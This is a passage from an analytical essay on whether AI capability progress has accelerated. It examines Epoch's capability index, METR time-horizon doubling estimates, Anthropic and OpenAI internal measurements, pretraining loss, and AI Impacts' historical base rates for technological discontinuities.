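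Frequent model releases explain part of the difference, but the result also depends on how noisy the simulated progress is. The real ECI's quarterly gains had a standard deviation of 3.8 points up to March 2024 and 1.6 points from then to June 2026. If the frontier follows a random walk with the later, smaller volatility, and its drift doubles from 16 to 32 points a year after nine quarters of data, the expected t-statistic reaches 2.4 after a single quarter at the faster drift. This is just above the threshold for a break date fixed in advance.

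At the earlier volatility, a doubling from 8 to 16 points a year would have an expected t-statistic of at most about 1.5, however long the later record became. A detector tuned to smooth progress could therefore work well today but would have been useless in 2024. It could also mistake a return of GPT-4-sized steps for an acceleration. The simulation models a single sudden change of pace, and Epoch notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

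### Doubling times from seven months to under four

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR revised its task set in January 2026 and published estimates from both the old and new sets (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

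| Estimate | Period or tasks | Doubling time (months) | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | since 2019 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 only | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023, old tasks | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023, new tasks | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| METR, November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 | 2.3 |

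Part of this decline comes from how the trend was measured, not from a change in the pace of AI. Much of the apparent drop from seven months to four comes from starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019. METR's January estimate for the whole period since 2019 was still about 196 days (6.4 months) on both sets of tasks. The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 to 131 days, although the interval for the old estimate (129 to 211 days) includes the new one.

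As with the ECI, the early trend rests on very few models. Epoch's copy of METR's original estimates gives yearly gains in the best horizon of 1.3, 0, 0 and 4.0 for 2020 to 2023, then 1.5 and 2.0 for 2024 and 2025. The two zeros reflect a lack of measured models between May 2020 and March 2023. The average gain rises by about 30%, from 1.3 to 1.8, but the t-statistic is only 0.3 because the 2023 gain was so large. Epoch's bent line gave a 40% acceleration from October 2024. If progress follows a random walk, an increase that small is well within the noise.

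The recent data alone contain little evidence of a bend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to results on the revised tasks: steady exponential growth, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Steady growth gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). A bend became visible only when Moss added older models, which were measured on the original tasks. It lies close to where the two datasets meet, as it did for North American fluorescent lamps. But Epoch also found a bend in the original data, so joining the datasets can't be the only cause.

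The shape chosen for the trend affects forecasts much more than it affects descriptions of the past. Steady growth predicts a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and a quadratic curve predicts it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the gap widens to more than two and a half years.

### When equal multiples aren't equal progress

A change in the slope of the time horizon implies a change in the pace of AI progress only if equal multiples of human time are about equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this with results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curve instead, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes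 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A flat stretch like this can create a false acceleration. If ability improves steadily, the horizon grows faster within the flat stretch and slows down again after it. The best models were inside the stretch from March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, until October 2024, when an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes. The effect should therefore have made progress look slower from late 2024, so it can't explain why it looked faster.

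METR's published trend largely avoids the problem. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its horizons are more like an ability score than a literal measure of human time.

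*BRIDGE* (2026) also supports a straight line as an overall description, finding that human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty across METR's tasks. But a line can fit well overall and still miss a flat stretch, where tasks get longer without getting much harder. Nobody knows whether there is another one among longer tasks. If there is, steady progress will again look like a sudden speed-up when the best models reach it. This is a greater concern for the 3.6-month estimate than for the change in 2024, because the latest models are at the long end of the scale.

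Estimates of how long people take are also least reliable for long tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR's January set had 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and that METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. METR (2026) says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. The noisiest points are at the end of the trend, where they have the most influence on its slope.

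Errors in human completion times affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that only one or two people had tried, and tasks that nobody had finished. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount moves the line on a log chart up or down without changing its slope.

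An error in the recorded task times would change the slope if it grew with task length, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. The measured horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

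Errors in human times are thus unlikely to explain the 2024 speed-up. The ECI doesn't use human times, and it accelerated too. But the agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they follow many of the same models and mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. A drift break in those fields is more likely than a run of lucky shocks, mainly because forecasts based on the old drift have repeatedly been too low. The size of the break is much less certain than Epoch's interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times suggests, because the estimate of the old drift depends almost entirely on how one counts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

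## Faster AI progress since late 2025: a jump, a new slope or an effect of timing

Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year from March 2024 to June 2026, with no obvious second change of slope. The evidence that progress has sped up again comes mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which released some of their internal measurements in November and December 2026.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

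Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, the use of AI in research, and the computing power used to train models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

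The main evidence METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if progress overall were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

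The estimate for the index is sensitive to the method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the all-developer estimate may differ from the original because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

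### A jump at Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two months after its previous leading model, Opus 4.6. Todd estimated from the AECI, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two. Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warned that if Anthropic had used more compute than the trend implied, later models might return to a slower pace.

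If progress made a single jump at Mythos, then Mythos was a tail event, and the drift should have stayed the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump. But Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit one, and adding the latest internal results raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Arithmetic also suggests that the jump accounts for only part of the speedup. A slope 1.9 times as steep adds about 11 months of progress over a year. Mythos supplied four of those months if it delivered six months of progress in two months, or six if it delivered eight. Other models supplied the remaining five to seven.

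dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, leaving out Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. After the jump, the slope was 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay then delayed the change of slope by ten weeks, because researchers need time to put a new model to use, and the ratio became 1.69.

This approach resembles adding a dummy variable for the jump year. It attributes part of the year's progress to Mythos itself, but its forecast is almost the same as METR's. METR's recent trend is about 29 points a year, and dprkay's fits have slopes of 27 to 29 after Mythos. The analyses differ mainly in the earlier pace, which was about 15 points a year if the break came in October 2025 and about 17 if it came at Mythos.

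Neither change of slope is statistically secure. Suppose the AECI is a random walk with the same volatility as Epoch's recent frontier, 1.6 points a quarter. METR's break, with six quarters before it and four after, then has a t-statistic of about 3.3, above the threshold of 2.95 for a date found by searching a long record. The break would no longer pass if the volatility were 1.8 or more, and one company's scores are probably more erratic than the whole industry's. For dprkay's change of slope, with eight quarters before Mythos and two after, t is about 2.1. With so few observations, even the threshold for a date fixed in advance is higher, at about 2.3.

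Some of the recent progress may also be temporary. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's trend for Anthropic's models is 34.8 points a year. These other models can't keep improving that much faster than the Mythos models without overtaking them. dprkay suggests that Anthropic is using Mythos to train its other models, which would help them catch up but would not let them keep that pace afterwards.

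### One doubling at each company

The industry frontier combines several companies' progress, which can hide when each company sped up. nostalgebraist (2024) looks at each company's best models separately, in an argument added to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's assessment appeared.

On this account, the 2024 break in the industry frontier, which Epoch AI places around the arrival of reasoning models, was a break in OpenAI's trend. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled and the company overtook its competitors, so its trend became the industry trend. Anthropic showed no such change in 2024. Its slope doubled in late 2025, from a slightly higher starting point than OpenAI's, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor. nostalgebraist asks whether both breaks had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning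 for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later.

Tracking only the best result in the industry can also shift the apparent date of a break. Suppose companies A and B both gain 16 points a year, with A 6 points ahead, and B then speeds up to 28 points a year. The best result keeps rising by 16 points a year for six months, until B overtakes A, and then rises by 28. An analyst who looks for a cause at the date of the bend will be looking six months after B sped up.

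nostalgebraist's argument explains why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already contains most of OpenAI's faster period but only Anthropic's slower one. The argument also offers a single explanation for two similar breaks. People attribute the later one to AI coding agents, but the agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused the earlier one.

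However, the argument doesn't explain why METR's break came eight months after Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Anthropic may have expanded this kind of training only later, but independent evidence is needed to show when. Two companies are also a small sample. A fairer test would list every developer that adopted reasoning training, determine the adoption dates without looking at the scores, and check whether each developer's slope doubled once at about that time.

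### Could AI assistance have doubled the pace?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. One may be hiring, which two of the 11 researchers quoted in the report mentioned.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if growth in compute stays the same, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour.

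Cotra estimates that labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive, allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

The same arithmetic gives the overall speed-up for the gains that staff reported at different times, before any allowance for harder ideas.

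| Time and model | Reported gain in researcher productivity | Implied overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 2 times | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Spring 2026, Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Autumn 2026, internal models | 12 times | 2.2 to 2.6 |

These figures are probably too high, especially the early ones. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, and reports that Ryan Greenblatt estimated the gain in spring 2026 at 1.6 times instead of 4.

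Even taken at face value, the reported gains from AI assistance in early 2026 were too small to double the pace of progress, so they can't explain a doubling that began in October 2025. By autumn 2026, AI assistance may have been strong enough to sustain the doubled pace. nostalgebraist's and METR's explanations could therefore both be right, if a change in training started the acceleration and AI assistance kept it going.

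### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss measures only the result of the first stage.

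*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes how to calculate pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. The model reads the start of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct one, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 100% would give zero. The pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens in a test set, and lower is better.

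*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The models gave the correct token a geometric average probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Because loss is already a logarithm, an analyst can treat its yearly fall like the yearly gain in any other performance series.

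### The bend in OpenAI's loss

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models, leaving out an internal one. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The ratio is large mainly because the old slope is close to zero, and that slope comes largely from a single step. At 0.022 a year, loss falls by 0.09 in four years, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A record that began with GPT-4 would give a much larger ratio, so the apparent size of the break depends on the starting date, as it does with the early capability scores.

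Part of the recent fall in loss also repeats earlier progress. GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, released in 2026. A frontier series, which tracks the best result to date, would show that improvement in 2025, and only models better than GPT-5.5 would count as further progress.

Measurement could also have affected the curve. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. If the new method uses 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference would hide more than two years of progress at the old pace. This would make the earlier slope look too shallow, but it could not cause a steep fall in 2026 unless the method changed again.

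The test set is another weakness, since it is small and consists of OpenAI's own code. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the share of code in the training data. If newer models trained on more code like OpenAI's, their loss on this test could fall faster than their loss on other text. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

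### Two years of research at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that requires no lasting change in the pace of research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. Spud's date is close to METR's break in February.

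gw suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, then trained several larger models in quick succession, using accumulated improvements and computing power that it could not previously exploit. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five or six months and notes that outsiders estimate three to four months for the largest training runs, so the schedule is plausible. gw does not claim that this definitely happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

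If delayed research caused the bend, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. But the pace need not return to 0.022 a year, because the delay would have made earlier progress look slow. Spreading the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 evenly from March 2023 to November 2026 gives about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice the old slope but only about a quarter of the recent one.

The cost of DNA sequencing followed a similar path after 2008, dropping quickly for four years before the average gain fell back. GPT-4.5's early result also fits gw's account, because OpenAI had shown that a lower loss was possible but took another year to build on it. However, the backlog explains only OpenAI's loss, not why Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in late 2025. AI assistance may also have helped OpenAI clear the backlog.

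### Why the capability indices did not bend with the loss

On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. Mowshowitz notes that losses from different companies aren't directly comparable, because developers use different tokens and data. It is more useful to compare the timing of any bends in the curves. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, a bend in its pretraining loss at the same time would need a separate explanation.

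Loss and capability can diverge widely in OpenAI's models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That gap equals well over a year of progress at the post-2024 pace, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Capability scores sped up in 2024 while OpenAI's loss hardly changed. Its loss then fell sharply in 2026, but Epoch's index and METR's own capability index, the MCI, stayed on trend. Because these changes came about two years apart, neither one confirms a break in the other series.

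According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that this may be why the loss breaks its trend while the indices do not. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its main reports.

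Reasoning models gained a lot by writing out more steps, which raised capability scores without lowering pretraining loss. If those gains shrank just as pretraining began to improve faster, the scores could have kept rising at about the same pace. A bend in the loss trend would then be a real break in pretraining, but not in AI progress as a whole.

### What data from 2027 would show

These explanations are easier to test on future results than on the few models already available. The table shows what each one predicts, assuming companies don't deliberately slow down.

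| Explanation | Prediction for 2027 |
|---|---|
| A jump at Mythos, with no change of slope | Anthropic's index gains about 15 to 17 points |
| A lasting change of slope at Anthropic | Anthropic's index gains about 27 to 29 points |
| One change of training method reaching companies at different times | Anthropic's slope stays near its new level, OpenAI's does not double again, and each late adopter speeds up once |
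| AI assistance that strengthens with each model | Anthropic's slope keeps rising, and other companies with strong internal models speed up too |
| Delayed research at OpenAI | OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.04 |
| A lasting change of slope in OpenAI's pretraining | OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.16 |
| Differences in the use of output tokens | Scores follow loss more closely among models that gain equally from longer output |
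| A measurement artefact in OpenAI's loss | The bend shrinks or disappears on larger test sets of other text |

A year of data should be enough to distinguish a jump alone from a steeper slope at Anthropic. With a volatility of 1.6 points a quarter, the standard deviation of a yearly gain is 3.2 points, and the two forecasts differ by at least 10 points. It will be harder to tell whether AI assistance is making progress faster and faster. If the slope rose from 29 to 35 points a year, the extra 6 points would be less than 2 standard deviations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that doesn't mean acceleration will occur.

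An answer may come sooner from OpenAI's loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the recent slope, or in about a year and a half at 0.04 a year.

A slowdown would be hard to interpret if companies adopted limits on pretraining loss, as Pachocki has proposed. They would pause at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The loss curve would then flatten whether or not OpenAI had run out of delayed research. Anthropic has warned that such limits could lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which case capability scores could keep rising quickly while pretraining loss stayed flat.

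## How the reading changes base rates for sudden AI progress

The research group AI Impacts collected examples of jumps in past technologies to judge how likely a jump is in AI. Its base rate counts tail events and structural breaks together, although the two have very different consequences.

### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends, including building height and the speed of transatlantic messages. It measures the size of a jump, which it calls a discontinuity, as the number of years the past rate of progress would have needed to produce the gain, minus the years that actually passed. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the five years that passed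 makes it a 95-year discontinuity.

They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of which were worth at least a century. A researcher assessed each one and called it robust if they judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. Only 14 were robust and worth at least a century, and they came from ten events. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists these events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. The bridge is a typical case. The longest suspension span had grown by 3.8 metres a year for a century before the bridge added more than 500 metres in 1931, according to *Description vs simulated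 prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020).

These counts don't show how often an ordinary technology jumps, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team asked the public for suggestions, offered a bounty and searched online for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts warns that its sample is heavily skewed towards jumps and therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound.

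The base rate also depends on whether it is measured by years, data points or progress. Large robust discontinuities occurred at a rate of 0.1% a year in the average trend, but they made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of total progress. On Epoch's index, 17 models set records over four years. For that period, the yearly rate implies a 0.4% chance of such a jump, while the rate per data point implies 21%. The 21% figure is probably too high for AI, because many historical records stood for years, which left more time for a large gain to build up.

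### Years of progress and standard deviations

Measuring a jump in years of progress ignores volatility. If a technology makes N years of progress in one year, that gain is (N − 1) × drift / volatility standard deviations above the drift, so the same N can be routine for one technology and practically impossible for another.

| Series | Drift | Volatility | Ten years' progress | Standard deviations above the drift |
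|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow technology | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Running example | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2.00 | 12 |
| Fast technology | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 18 |

With normal noise, the slow technology makes ten years' progress in one year about once every 28 years. AI Impacts subtracts the year that passed, so its ten-year threshold requires a gain of 0.22, which happens about once every 44 years without any change in the technology. To make ten years' progress in a year, the fast technology would have to improve more than sevenfold, which normal noise would essentially never produce.

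Slow trends can therefore add many jumps to a collection that are only noise. Grace accepts this for book production, where the data points are up to a century apart and being a century ahead of the curve isn't very surprising. The robust label removes many such cases, but it doesn't add back jumps in fast technologies that fell short of the threshold. The 2008 fall in DNA sequencing costs was 14 standard deviations above the earlier average but amounted to only seven years of progress. AI Impacts would score it as a six-year discontinuity and leave it out.

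AI has the same problem. AI Impacts examined two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no ten-year discontinuity in either. But at the recent pace, ten years of progress on Epoch's index would be 160 points, eight times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so a jump could be far outside the usual range for AI and still not count as a ten-year discontinuity.

### Breaks inside the count

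AI Impacts also counts some breaks as jumps because of how it treats changes in the earlier rate. The researchers usually keep the old rate as their baseline after one discontinuity, but they start a new trend after two in a row.

Suppose a technology gains 0.02 a year for 20 years, and its drift then rises to 0.50 without any shocks. The first gain of 0.50 counts as a 24-year discontinuity. The second counts as about 11 years, measured against the average of all earlier gains. From the third gain on, 0.50 is the normal rate, so later gains add no more jumps. The single drift break therefore adds two jumps to the count.

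High-temperature superconductors followed a similar pattern. Discoveries in 1986 and 1987 produced discontinuities of 26, 140 and 10 years, and the record temperature then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. The Great Eastern was more like a tail event. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. The list of ten events includes both the ship and one of the superconductors, but only the superconductor was followed by faster progress.

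Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace suggests that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link comes from the method itself, because a sharp rise in drift creates discontinuities under it.

The link between discontinuities and changes of pace is also weaker for a single jump than for a whole trend. Of the 20 trends with discontinuities, 14 (70%) had a change of pace at the same time. But if each of those 14 trends changed pace once, and each change came with one or two discontinuities, only 16% to 32% of the 88 discontinuities came with a change. For someone who has just seen one jump in AI, that range is a better starting estimate than 70% of the chance that the pace has changed too.

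The spread of jumps across trends is another clue. If jumps are independent tail events with the same rate in every trend, they should be scattered at random. The expected numbers below are based on that assumption.

| Discontinuities | Number | Trends with at least one (expected) | Trends with two or more (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 20 (34) | 14 (26) |
| Robust | 20 | 16 (16) | 4 (4) |
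| Robust, at least 100 years | 14 | 12 (12) | 2 (2) |

The full set of jumps is concentrated in about half of the trends, as we would expect if some trends are slow and noisy or contain breaks. The robust jumps are spread across trends almost exactly as we would expect by chance, which seems to favour tail events. However, the robust label tends to exclude the second jump in a run. Grace didn't count the second great pyramid as robust because the first had made it unclear how the trend should continue. A break would produce a run of jumps, so the near-perfect match with chance is only weak evidence against breaks.

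### Counting tail events and counting breaks

Suppose a sample chosen without regard to jumps contains 3 jumps like the one in year 21 per 1,000 series-years. Heavy-tailed noise produces the same rate in the running example. The chance of at least one jump in the next ten years is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%, whether the jumps are tail events or the first years of drift breaks.

But a tail event adds its excess of 0.60 only once, while a drift break to 0.40 also adds 0.20 in every later year. If the jump comes in the first year, a tail event leaves the technology 1.8 times as advanced after ten years as it would have been without the jump, and a break leaves it 11 times as advanced.

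Combining the chance of a jump with its effect gives an expected extra log growth over ten years of 0.018 if jumps are tail events and 0.045 if they start structural breaks. Over 30 years, these rise to 0.054 and 0.315. The tail-event figure grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, while the structural-break figure grows almost with its square, so confusing the two matters most for long forecasts.

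To estimate how likely a technology is to be in a fast period now, an analyst needs to know how long fast periods last as well as how often breaks start them. If fast periods begin at a rate of 3 per 1,000 years of ordinary progress and last ten years each, a technology spends about 3% of its time in one. If they last 50 years, the share is 13%. AI Impacts' summary figures give the number of jumps but not the length of the fast periods that followed, so an analyst can't estimate this probability from them.

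### Base rates after a break

The old base rate applies only while the process that produced it continues. The table below shows the chance of at least one gain of 0.80 or more in the next ten years of the running example, depending on whether a break has already happened.

| Current state | Normal noise | Student t noise (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03% | 3% |
| Drift doubled to 0.40 | 4% | 9% |
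| Volatility doubled to 0.30 | 21% | 19% |

Doubling the volatility makes another such jump about 650 times as likely if the noise is normally distributed, but only about six times as likely with the heavier tail, which already allowed for large shocks.

Even a modest chance of a break can outweigh the old base rate. With the weights used earlier for the forecast of year 26 (30% for a drift break and 20% for a volatility break), the ten-year chance under normal noise is about 5%, mostly because of the possible volatility break. Using the historical figure of 0.03% because the evidence for a break is inconclusive means assuming that there was no break.

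Measuring jumps in years of progress can hide this change in drift. A gain of 0.80 equals four years of progress at a drift of 0.20, but only two once the drift has doubled. So a technology can improve twice as fast while discontinuities, measured against its new trend, become rarer. For AI safety, a low chance of another discontinuity is not very reassuring if the new trend alone reaches dangerous capabilities much sooner.

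### Are past technologies a fair comparison for AI?

The main reason to pool data across technologies is that AI's record is too short to show how often its rate of progress changes. Pooling also guards against assuming that AI is special. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments that AI progress should jump more often than progress in other technologies and finds none convincing. One of these arguments is that a developer who has built one advanced system can cheaply run many copies of it, but this is true of all software, and the new copies usually replace slightly worse programs already in wide use.

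A less selective sample also gives a low rate. *a prior for technological discontinuities* classifies 12 of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, or 24%, as having had a big discontinuity. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share falls to 8% and the rate is roughly 0.1% a year. For AI, the paper raises the estimate to 0.6% a year, based on a 30% chance that the technology jumps at all and a 2% chance each year if it does. That adjustment is admittedly unprincipled, and the judgements about which technologies had discontinuities are subjective.

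In a reply, an AI Impacts researcher pointed out that the list mixes broad fields such as robotics with narrow products such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it will probably have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. AI is a broad field, which is a reason to expect a higher rate. But a jump in cancer diagnosis might have little bearing on the risks that concern safety researchers. The base rate for a jump somewhere in AI can therefore be high even if the rate for any particular dangerous capability is low.

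AI Impacts' pool may overstate the rate of discontinuities in general measures of AI capability. Of its 88 discontinuities, 73 came from 16 trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships. Trends in how well a product does its main job are closer to what capability tests are meant to measure, and they had about 0.3 discontinuities each, compared with about 4.6 for the single-feature trends.

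The best counterargument is that AI can speed up its own development. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable models do more research, which produces still more capable models. If the loop is strong enough, the drift keeps rising without any single large jump. We can't estimate how likely that is by counting past jumps, and AI Impacts itself says that such growth would look much like a discontinuity from the outside.

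AI Impacts answers that feedback loops are common and rarely move fast enough to dominate, but it would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is some evidence for a strong loop. Davidson treats this finding as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards.

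Progress in other technologies also speeds up without self-improvement. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) finds that the first version of a technology almost always has little practical use and that the technology then improves very quickly. A fairer base rate for AI might therefore come from technologies at the same stage of development, although Korzekwa did not rigorously check how widely the pattern holds.

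The right base rate also depends on what is being forecast. Past technologies may be a good guide to how quickly people adopt AI even if they are a poor guide to how quickly its capabilities improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society.

Pooled data are most useful as a starting point. A low base rate delays the conclusion that the drift has changed, but a few years of AI's own results should be able to outweigh that base rate. In the running example, suppose the prior chance of a drift break in year 21 is 0.3%. With normal noise, the gain of 0.80 raises the probability to 20%, and two further gains of 0.40 raise it to about 60%. With the heavier tail, the same three gains raise it to about 44%.

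### A forecast revised after METR's findings

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has published forecasts often enough to show how forecasters act on a structural break. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. One important reason was that the new model predicted a smaller research speedup from AI before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) then found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

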